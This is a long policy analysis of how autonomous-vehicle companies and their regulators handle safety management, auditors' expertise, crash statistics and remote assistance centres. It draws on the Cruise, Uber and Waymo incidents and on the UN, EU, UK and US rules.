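Even if Cruise had acted in complete good faith, its plan showed a poor understanding of how people watch video. Officials who did not know about the dragging had to notice it in one of nine panes, in under a minute, and then ask about it. Unlike these officials, the lifeguard who missed a drowning swimmer on a small screen knew what to look for. A human factors specialist would probably have told the presenters to describe the dragging before playing the video.

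Cruise's failure differs from the shuttle company's, where a supervisor did not pass on a warning. At Cruise the information reached a large part of the company within hours, so an auditor who tested only internal reporting might have rated it well. A regulator who took the organisational explanation seriously would look at what the company tells outsiders. It could require the company to answer fixed questions in writing within a day of a crash, including whether the vehicle moved after the impact and where the injured person was. It could also require the company to hand over the original video file and have a named executive certify that the account is complete.

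Cruise paused its operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors blamed poor leadership, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024). Cruise spoke of rebuilding trust, but Stanford CIS objected that being trusted is different from being trustworthy, and that Cruise should ask how to earn trust in the first place. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

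### The background of the people in charge

*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) comes close to attributing the Uber crash in Tempe to engineers who neglected people. It cites a 2001 observation by the psychologist James Reason that aviation's managers and regulators had technical and operational competence but were unaware of organisational matters. Reason was writing about another industry 17 years before the crash, so his observation cannot establish what Uber's managers knew.

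The NTSB found that Uber lacked people with a background in safety management. This is good evidence that expertise was missing, but not that engineering training was the reason. A head of operations trained in law or economics, with no experience of safety management, could have left the same gap. Production pressure explains the move to one driver at least as well as engineering training does, since Uber said the change allowed it to run more cars.

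Some details also suggest that people at Uber knew that drivers' attention could lapse. The company told drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, partly to keep them alert, and it installed cameras that could have shown whether they did. The failure was that supervisors seldom looked at the videos, which suggests that managers gave the risk a low priority or assumed that someone else was handling it. A course on automation complacency might not have changed that priority or that assumption.

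Cruise fits the argument even less well. The employees who briefed officials included members of its legal, government affairs and systems integrity teams, and the executives who later left included the heads of several non-engineering departments. An engineer's message helped the company learn what had happened. The commentator Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. This is one person's opinion, but industry habits are a possible rival explanation. Engineers at an aircraft maker and at a software company may have similar degrees but learn very different ideas about what to tell a regulator.

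The crashes provide even less evidence about regulators' training. In Arizona, no official reviewed Uber's test plan, so the training of the state's officials made no difference. The California DMV acted firmly once it knew that the Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

Two crashes cannot show how much managers' expertise affects safety, because researchers chose to study them for their bad outcomes. Other companies may have had managers with the same training and no serious crash. Uber's recovery does not isolate the effect of expertise either, because Uber made several changes. It hired experienced safety managers, including one from aviation, but it also put a second person back in each car, added live monitoring of drivers' attention, and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

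Investigators could collect better evidence with little extra effort. The NTSB recorded how many hours the Tempe driver had available for sleep on the nights before the crash, and her traffic offences going back to 2008. But its final report records little about the head of operations, who was also the safety manager, beyond a lack of experience in safety management.

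## What rules for autonomous vehicles require, and who checks it

Arizona did not review Uber's plans for test drives, so nobody outside the company had a reason to ask what its head of operations knew about managing safety. Governments have since written rules that would give an official a reason to ask. Whether the official would do so depends on whether the rules require a safety management system (SMS), which human and organisational factors they name, who audits the company and what those auditors know, and what happens once the vehicles are in service.

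### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they fall under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country decides whether to turn into law. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why to the forum in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice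 and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

The June vote did not make Regulation 185 law. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to enter into force about a month later, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent governments a formal notice in which it was still a draft. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The guidance on how to apply both texts is also unfinished. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

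Both texts require the manufacturer to run a safety management system (SMS). According to Sidley's summary, the January draft required independent auditors from inside and outside the company to examine the SMS periodically.

The draft guidance lists what the auditor should find in the manufacturer's safety policy, which the accountable executive must approve. The policy must set out principles and objectives, recognise the risks of the work throughout the life of the automated driving system (ADS), and show evidence of commitment. It must also describe the "organisational structure and safety governance elements" and explain how the company will engage its staff in a safety culture. One proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs concerns whether that structure suits the organisation's needs. Other clauses cover competence, training and communication.

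These are organisational factors, and an auditor could make extensive use of them. At the shuttle company, the auditor could cite the governance clause to ask whether the supervisor can take a shuttle out of service. But the headings do not include staffing, workload or fatigue, so the auditor would have to think of those unprompted.

Some of the proposed changes to the guidance would make the checks easier to pass. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one change deletes a sentence saying that competence should be "actively developed and maintained through structured training". The auditor would instead check "the existence and maintenance of SMS training plans". Another change replaces a reference to "effective communication channels" with one to the existence of channels. The drafters wanted to streamline the text, and the guidance cannot add to or remove the regulation's duties. But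 an auditor who followed the new wording closely could pass the shuttle company because its technician was able to email a supervisor, without checking what the supervisor did next. Transport Canada took about 20 years to move from checking that railways had the required processes to checking in every audit whether those processes worked.

### The person in the vehicle and the people behind it

The UN texts cover the person using the vehicle in much more detail. Some ADS features hand the driving back to a user, and the vehicle must keep checking that this user is awake and correctly seated. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed further rules for these handovers (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). The vehicle would stop its entertainment when a handover began, and would cancel the handover if the user did not respond properly in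 time. An engineer who helped to design a warning will already know what it means, and draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) tells manufacturers to test with people who resemble the likely users, "not limited to engineers".

This is good human factors work. Muhammad and colleagues found the same pattern inside car companies, where human factors knowledge went mainly into the vehicle's interface. The staff who keep a fleet running get less attention. In spring 2026 the working group that wrote the rules listed remote assistance among the subjects that the original texts do not address.

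The main duties also fall on the manufacturer, which may not be the company that runs the vehicles. If the shuttle company had bought its shuttles from someone else, the authority would audit the seller's SMS, but the night workshop would be in a different company. In October the European Commission proposed dividing responsibilities between operators and manufacturers. Authorities could also approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as they already do with tyres and lights, but Britain said at the same meeting that this might make it unclear who is legally responsible. A single shuttle could then involve a software supplier, a vehicle maker and an operator, and each would have reason to think another was looking after the sensor brackets.

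Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them, report serious occurrences and send periodic reports. In the draft global regulation, reportable occurrences included an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required a vehicle to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, complained that the injury trigger could cover someone who went to a pharmacy for a bandage. These triggers may well catch too many trivial injuries. They also miss problems that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the longer shifts that made the shuttle drivers less attentive. The Commission has proposed adding indicators that give earlier warning, and formally linking the findings to corrective action and a review of the approval.

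### Why the auditor's judgement matters more

The UN texts contain few checks as objective as a laboratory test of a brake hose. For example, they require that an ADS not cause a collision, but Sidley notes that they set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Under the global regulation, a country can choose whether to run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results.

The general standard is that an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they define that driver. They may use data on real drivers or a description of good driving behaviour, with no presumption that either is better. A manufacturer that compares its ADS with all the drivers in a city, including drunk and exhausted ones, has an easier standard to meet than one that uses only sober and attentive drivers. The auditor has to notice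 this difference and decide whether it matters, because no instrument will detect it.

Changes in software make the auditor's job even harder. Japan pointed out in October 2026 that some systems now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. An authority that cannot follow how the model makes decisions has to rely more on how the company tests the software, monitors it in use and responds to problems, all of which fall under the SMS.

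The alliance supported adopting the global regulation but argued that rules about a company's processes set no minimum level of safety, because they depend on "the personnel and judgment involved". It thinks bringing in a third party does not solve this, and would prefer measurable requirements for the vehicle's performance.

The alliance's members would benefit from lighter audits, but its description is fair. If the result of an audit depends on who carries it out, the auditor's knowledge is part of the safety system. The alliance would prefer performance standards, but its own comments quote NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics needed for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". A regulator that stopped judging companies today would therefore have little to use instead.

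### What auditors have to know

According to the alliance, the draft global regulation would require manufacturers to document the qualifications of individual employees who worked on simulation tools. But the draft did not clearly specify what auditors of the SMS had to know or how often they had to visit. It also left open what would qualify someone to review a safety case independently, and whether the reviewer could be an employee of the manufacturer. The drafters made mostly minor changes between January and June.

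Regulation 185 has a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether it also applied to authorities that only receive an approval from another country. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative replied that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals. This is sensible, because only the granting authority carries out the audit. But the other countries then have to accept a judgement about an organisation that their staff never visited. A manufacturer that expects awkward questions in one country might apply in another instead. The Commission's October proposals include harmonised audits of safety management systems, which would make choosing a country in this way less attractive.

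There are smaller gaps as well. Britain found requirements in Regulation 185 that had no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that matched no requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants in a separate discussion of virtual testing listed the qualifications of authorities and technical services (the bodies that inspect on an authority's behalf) among the unresolved issues.

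The alliance went further and claimed that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft. It gave no figures, and it was arguing against such assessments. Still, an authority could easily disprove the claim by publishing who its assessors are and what they have studied.

A new UN workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October 2026, chaired by Canada, France and Japan. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers. The workshop is meant to exchange good practice, so it would be a natural place to decide what an SMS auditor should know. Inspectors and carmakers know a lot about testing vehicles, but they might need prompting to invite people who have spent their careers auditing railways or chemical plants.

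### The European Union and Britain

The EU already had its own rules, in Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation's introduction, published on EUR-Lex, explains that automated driving systems are so complex that performance tests are not enough. The manufacturer must also produce documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system (SMS). The approval authority audits the SMS, and the manufacturer has to keep reporting on its vehicles in service. The EU will probably bring the new UN regulation into its approval system as well, according to Inside Global Tech.

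The 2022 regulation is more specific about auditors than the global one. Following an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, it requires them to be competent in two engineering standards. One covers functional safety, or dangers from faulty components, and the other covers dangers that arise when every component works but the design cannot cope with the situation. Auditors must also be able to relate both to cybersecurity. The required competences do not include human factors or the management of organisations.

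This nearly writes into law the neglect that critics describe. An auditor with these qualifications could trace the effects of a loose bracket through the shuttle's software but might never have learned how to interview a technician who is afraid of losing their job. An authority is free to send a second person with that skill, but a busy authority will probably send only the people it is required to send.

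Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two kinds of company. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during journeys. Both companies must be of good repute and competent to do their jobs. The Act does not itself require a safety management system, but ministers can set more detailed requirements in regulations.

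This division is a clear improvement on the UN texts for an operator like the shuttle company, because the regulator would have a licence holder to question about the night crew. The depth of that questioning will depend on the regulations. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself, and the government consulted on these in 2026. The principles are meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If they dealt only with driving behaviour, only the regulations would cover the organisation running the vehicles.

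The Act is stronger on what happens after an accident. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent others, without assigning blame, much as the Scandinavian boards do for railways. It also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Such an offence should deter conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging in San Francisco. The Act does not specify the inspectors' professions, so the government may or may not include a human factors specialist among the first appointments.

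### California

A company in California needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy autonomous vehicles, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV's 2018 rules on driverless vehicles required a company testing without anyone on board to train its remote operators and certify that each had completed the training, but did not require an SMS. The commission asked for a passenger safety plan from companies that wanted to run driverless passenger services.

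Companies also had to report collisions to the DMV within ten days. The DMV proposed a broad revision of its rules in April 2025. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police officers to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. The state's most effective power is to suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. DMV officials can easily check a training certificate, but unless they know enough to assess the course, they depend on the company's word that the training was good.

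### The federal government in Washington

An SMS requirement is hard to fit into American law. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles against them, and assessing a company's management takes judgement. Inside Global Tech reported that the United States had no federal ADS safety rule in force in May 2026. The existing standards are designed mainly around human drivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has also been looking for standards to remove. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency asked for comments on "vestigial" rules that may no longer serve a safety purpose.

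The law might not prevent NHTSA from requiring a company to produce a safety case. The alliance itself suggested putting this duty in an ordinary regulation, like those on reporting and record-keeping, rather than in a safety standard. NHTSA could then check the documents and audit the company without approving vehicles in advance.

In January 2025 the agency proposed a similar scheme, AV STEP, a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would have reviewed a company's safety case and safety management system. It had not turned the proposal into a rule by the spring of 2026. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include safety management systems, remote assistance and operational oversight, maintenance, and fleet operations. On paper, this would cover the people who run and maintain the vehicles better than the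 UN texts do.

NHTSA plans to publish the chapters separately as drafts and then combine them. The consultation runs until 31 July 2027, and the agency may extend it. Companies will be free to ignore the result, as many ignored the voluntary self-assessments before the Tempe crash, so a voluntary chapter would mostly help companies that already want to manage safety well. Congress could change this. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a clearer federal framework.

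Any new duty would fall on NHTSA, which has shrunk. It "reportedly had 554 active employees" in January 2026, 30 per cent below its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The total covers all of the agency's work, including fuel economy and seat belts, so it does not show how many people work on automated vehicles. NHTSA was slow to issue rules even before the cuts. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had issued six, all late.

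There seem to be no published figures on how many of the 554 have training in human factors or in how organisations manage safety. NHTSA has some knowledge of human factors. In 2018 it published human factors design guidance for vehicles in which a person must supervise the automation or take over from it. That work concerns drivers, however, and an expert in dashboard warnings may know little about rosters or reporting lines. NHTSA's *Research and Rulemaking Activities on Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* explains that the agency already reports to Congress twice a year on its automated vehicle work. It could add a paragraph to those reports counting its staff by profession. Without such a count, nobody can test the claim that engineers dominate the agency.

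After deployment, NHTSA relies on investigations, recalls and incident reports. In 2026 it asked for approval to continue its incident reporting for another three years, with shorter requirements focused on "safety critical information". The agency can use crash reports to decide where to look after something has gone wrong, and some people think these reports are all it needs.

### Whether good crash statistics are enough

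One view is that a regulator should monitor a fleet's crash record and leave the organisation behind it alone. Pedestrians care whether a vehicle will hit them and have no reason to care about its maker's safety policy. If a fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers, its software, maintenance and management must together be working. The regulator would also avoid having to judge the organisation's safety culture, which is difficult.

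The results so far are good. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reported that its vehicles had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It calculated that they had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The Congressional Research Service warns that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the safety of automated vehicles, and that their results vary. A company that publishes its own comparison also chooses which human drivers to compare itself with. But a difference as large as Waymo's is unlikely to be due to chance or the method of comparison.

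Deaths are much harder to assess, because human drivers kill so few people per mile. The American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, and one is close enough for a rough calculation. If a fleet has exactly that rate, the chance that it drives *m* hundred million miles without a death is e^(−m). To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, an analyst needs this chance to fall to 5 per cent:

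e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

The fleet therefore has to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone. After 127 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 28 per cent chance of having killed no one. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles. Showing that a fleet has at most half the human death rate takes 600 million miles without a death. The analyst also has to decide which deaths to count, for instance whether to include a death caused by a speeding driver who hits a queue of cars, one of which is an empty autonomous vehicle.

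Large fleets can cover these distances. A greater problem is that the calculation assumes the fleet stays the same throughout. If a company's vehicles drive four million miles a week and receive new software every six weeks, they will take 75 weeks to reach 300 million miles and will use about a dozen versions, each for 24 million miles. A version exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 79 per cent chance of killing nobody in its six weeks, and one twice as dangerous would still have a 62 per cent chance.

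A change in staffing can weaken the inference just as much, and the company is less likely to record it as a change. Imagine a fleet that starts out very safe, at 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. After 240 million miles, managers halve the crews who clean and check the sensors, and the rate rises to 1.5. By 300 million miles the expected number of deaths is:

(2.4 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 1.5) = 1.38

If the company's fleet were 50 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, the company would still have about a 25 per cent chance (e^(−1.38)) of being able to present a record of no deaths over 300 million miles.

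Successive versions of the software have a lot in common, so an analyst can reasonably apply some of the crash evidence from earlier versions to a new one. How much depends on what the company changed, how it tested the change and whether anyone considered the effect on drivers or technicians. To find that out, the analyst has to look at the company's management of change, which is part of its SMS, so crash statistics can't replace oversight of the organisation.

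Minor crashes provide quicker feedback. If injuries happen once per million miles, a fleet needs only about three million injury-free miles to reach the same confidence, and this fleet would drive that far in less than a week. Regulators should use such data. But minor crashes and fatal ones can have different causes, and Uber's earlier collisions were little guide to what would happen in Tempe. Some dangers also arise so rarely that ordinary driving is unlikely to expose them. Millions of ordinary miles would not have revealed how a Cruise vehicle behaved with a person trapped underneath it.

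Small operators can't use this argument. The shuttle fleet drives 1,000 km a day, so it would need more than 1,300 years to cover 300 million miles.

A good record over a long distance is still a sound reason for a regulator to visit a company less often and send its few specialists elsewhere. It would be reasonable to also require the company to report major changes in staffing as well as software, so that the regulator knows when the record is out of date.

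### The regimes compared

The table shows what each regime requires and who checks it. The entries for the UN texts are based partly on drafts, and those for California cover the 2018 permit rules and the later police powers.

| Regime | Is an SMS required? | Human and organisational factors named | Who checks, and with what competence | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, in force from late January 2027 at the earliest | Yes | Governance, commitment, culture, competence, training and communication; detailed rules on handing control to a user | The approval authority or its technical service; a paragraph on competence covers authorities that grant approvals | Monitoring, reports of serious occurrences and periodic reports |
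| Global Technical Regulation 26, binding only where a country adopts it | Yes | Largely the same | An assessor chosen under national law; the draft left auditors' qualifications unclear | Largely the same |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Mainly through the manufacturer's SMS | The approval authority; auditors need competence in two engineering standards and a grasp of cybersecurity | Reports on vehicles in service |
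| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not in the Act; regulations could add it | The company's repute and competence; the operator's duty to deal with problems | Government officials and incident inspectors; the Act names no profession | Investigations without blame; offences for false or withheld information |
| California | No | Training of remote operators; a passenger safety plan | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission; no specified expertise in human factors | Collision reports, suspension of permits and police notices |
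| US federal government | No; voluntary guidance is in preparation | Possible chapters on the SMS, remote assistance and maintenance | No routine audit; no published figures on staff training in human factors | Incident reports, investigations and recalls |

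## How an inspector would examine a remote assistance centre

The first UN texts on automated driving leave out remote assistance. This omission matters because removing the driver does not remove human factors. Software does not get tired or look at a phone, but remote assistants can, so a company without drivers could still have problems like those Uber had in Tempe.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published the replies together, beginning with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's head of operations replied that the company's automated driving system is designed to eliminate human errors such as distraction and fatigue. The same letter describes a programme for managing fatigue among the people who advise the system.

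### Jobs in a driverless service

When a Waymo vehicle encounters an ambiguous situation, its ADS sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent responds, for example by confirming what a camera shows or suggesting a path around an obstacle, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. Waymo says the ADS can reject the advice and resolves most of its questions before an agent answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles.

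A more senior team deals with collisions, police and tow trucks. After a crash like Cruise's, a team member may have to work out from a camera image whether a person is under the vehicle. Roadside crews fetch vehicles that cannot continue. Mechanics repair the fleet, service staff clean it, and other employees update the maps and mark closed roads. Hotline staff answer calls from fire crews. Managers decide when new software is ready for release and when a fault is serious enough to take vehicles off the road.

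An inspector should start by finding out what the staff can make a vehicle do, because job titles can mislead. Tesla wrote in its reply to Markey that its remote assistants may, as a last resort, take direct control of a vehicle at up to 10 mph, which most people would call driving.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its ADS to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

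Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some signals failed as early as noon, and by about 3 p.m. the company's own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the count includes some ordinary stops in heavy traffic.

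*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the evening. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters on their way to the substation had to move another vehicle themselves. In the end the mayor contacted the company directly.

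City officials admit that their records undercount the incidents and that they cannot easily separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the power cut. But the hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers got no effective response to five calls until the mayor sent a text message. Waymo therefore had six months' notice that its hotline could fail when the city was busy.

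Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation partly supports this. The company wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. A management of change procedure that counted fleet growth as a change might have caught that a rule suited to a small fleet was still in place.

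Software also contributed, because an ADS that needed less confirmation would have sent fewer requests. Waymo's remedies include a way to mark a blacked-out region so that vehicles there send fewer requests, and an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo representatives at a city hearing in March 2026 also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. The representatives declined to say when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

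### School buses

The school bus violations began as a software fault, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a school bus, the ADS sometimes classified itself as being in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. In this account, the software alone caused the behaviour, with no contribution from a remote agent.

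The first known case occurred on 22 September. An internal Waymo committee decided on 30 October to send out a correction, and a safety board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while buses picked up and dropped off children, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five of the 19 came after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November, although some vehicles did not receive the update until later that month. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend its service because it believed the correction was enough.

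On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Austin passed another school bus, this time after a response from a remote assistance agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. Its ADS then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

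The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have had a poor picture, misread the question or felt pressed for time, and each would need a different remedy.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The companies' assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the ADS can check the path against its own sensor data. But if the ADS requests help because it cannot tell whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

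### The federal warning

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. The agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning a weakness in the design rather than a broken part. It asked companies to present their solutions at meetings that month.

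NHTSA named no company and described no incident in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases also involved slow or absent staff. Failing to recognise a flare is a software problem, but the ambulance in San Francisco also had to wait for someone to answer a telephone and send a crew. A company could greatly improve its flare detection and still keep dispatchers waiting on the phone. California has addressed part of this problem. Since July 2026, state law has required driverless vehicle companies to maintain a dedicated emergency line, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

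### How many assistants are enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of 1,000 vehicles makes 500 requests an hour and that each request takes an assistant one minute. Twelve assistants can handle 720 requests an hour (12 × 60), so they are busy 69 per cent of the time (500/720). If requests arrive at random, the average wait is about three seconds.

A power cut then raises the rate to 2,000 requests an hour:

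2,000 − 720 = 1,280

The backlog at first grows by 1,280 vehicles an hour, or about 21 a minute. Growth slows because a waiting vehicle makes no further requests, and it stops when 640 vehicles are waiting. The other 360 make two requests an hour each, and the assistants can handle exactly that total of 720. Nearly two-thirds of the fleet is then standing still, and each stopped vehicle waits almost an hour for an answer that takes one minute to give.

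To keep up, the company would need at least 2,000/60 = 33.3 assistants, which means 34. Those 34 would be busy 98 per cent of the time and, because requests arrive unevenly, the average wait would be over a minute. With 40 assistants, the average wait would fall to about two seconds.

An engineer who tested the service by sending one request over a good connection would find no faults. The video would be sharp, the reply would take a fraction of a second to reach the vehicle, and the ADS would carry it out correctly. If the test request skipped the queue, the engineer would not notice the 640 vehicles in it.

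Researchers had described this problem before the power cut. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many remote operators a driverless taxi fleet needs to keep the chance of demand exceeding staff at one in 1,000 when requests arrive in groups. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 operators could meet normal demand across the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. An emergency that stopped many vehicles at once could produce 147,000 requests, nearly eight for every operator.

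A regulator who looked only at average waits would also miss the problem. If the power cut in the example lasted one hour, the twelve assistants would need more than an hour and a half afterwards to clear the queue, but the average wait for the whole week would be about half a minute. An inspector should ask for the longest waits and the hour in which they occurred.

### What researchers know about remote operators

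The number of assistants matters only if each one understands what they are looking at. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A remote assistant has to build it in seconds from video, often of a street they have never visited.

Too much or too little work can harm an operator's situation awareness. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a 2021 review of the research, warns that every extra piece of information takes effort to process, while an operator who gets very few requests in a shift may become less vigilant. How a centre assigns requests also matters, for instance whether a new one can interrupt an operator who is still handling another. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested how one operator coped with parallel requests from several vehicles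 at road works. According to its review of earlier work, researchers still need to establish how much switching between vehicles impairs an operator's performance and how many vehicles one person can manage.

Better equipment may improve agents' awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards reported better awareness, and no higher workload, when they received touch signals, with or without visual ones, than when they had visual signals alone. Both results are self-ratings from questionnaires, and someone who misses a hazard may not know that their awareness was poor. The participants also watched continuously, unlike Waymo's agents.

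In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight videos of driving scenes, paused each video, and asked what was happening and what could happen next. Ten people are too few to set a standard, but an inspector could use the same method. In *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, Linkov and Vanžura (2021) concluded that interrupting the operator with questions suits a closed track but not public roads, where eye tracking and trained observers work better. Their paper is about remote driving, but an inspector could adapt its advice to an assistance centre by freezing the screen during a drill to ask what is behind the vehicle, and only watching during a live shift.

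This research does not yet give an inspector a safe maximum number of requests per hour. A company would have to justify its limit with data on its own staff.

### What two inspectors would ask for

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the San Francisco power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator that agreed could send two inspectors with different training to examine a remote assistance centre.

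The technical inspector would ask for measurements of delay, picture quality and lost connections, and for the logs that link each answer to the agent who gave it. The inspector would cut the connection and check that the vehicle finds a safe place to stop, then send a dangerous path and check that the ADS refuses it. The inspector would record a failure if the vehicle kept following an old instruction, or if staff could use functions the company had not trained them to use. A good technical inspector would also send the system 2,000 simulated requests an hour, which would test whether the computers could handle the load but not whether the staff could.

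The human factors inspector would ask how many people were at their desks, what they were doing and what happened when they fell behind.

| Evidence | What would satisfy the inspector | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rosters | Login records that show enough assistants in every hour, after breaks | A plan that works only on weekly averages or with regular overtime |
| Workload data | Waiting times and wrong answers for each hour of the day and of the shift | No record of errors, or waits that often exceed the company's own limit |
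| Drills | An unannounced surge late at night, with emergency calls at the same time | A drill for which managers called in extra staff beforehand |
| Interviews | Assistants who can describe a recent mistake and what changed afterwards | Staff who hide mistakes or dare not take a break |
| Records of stopped operations | Dates on which a shift manager reduced the fleet, and the reasons | No reductions, despite hours when the queue was out of control |

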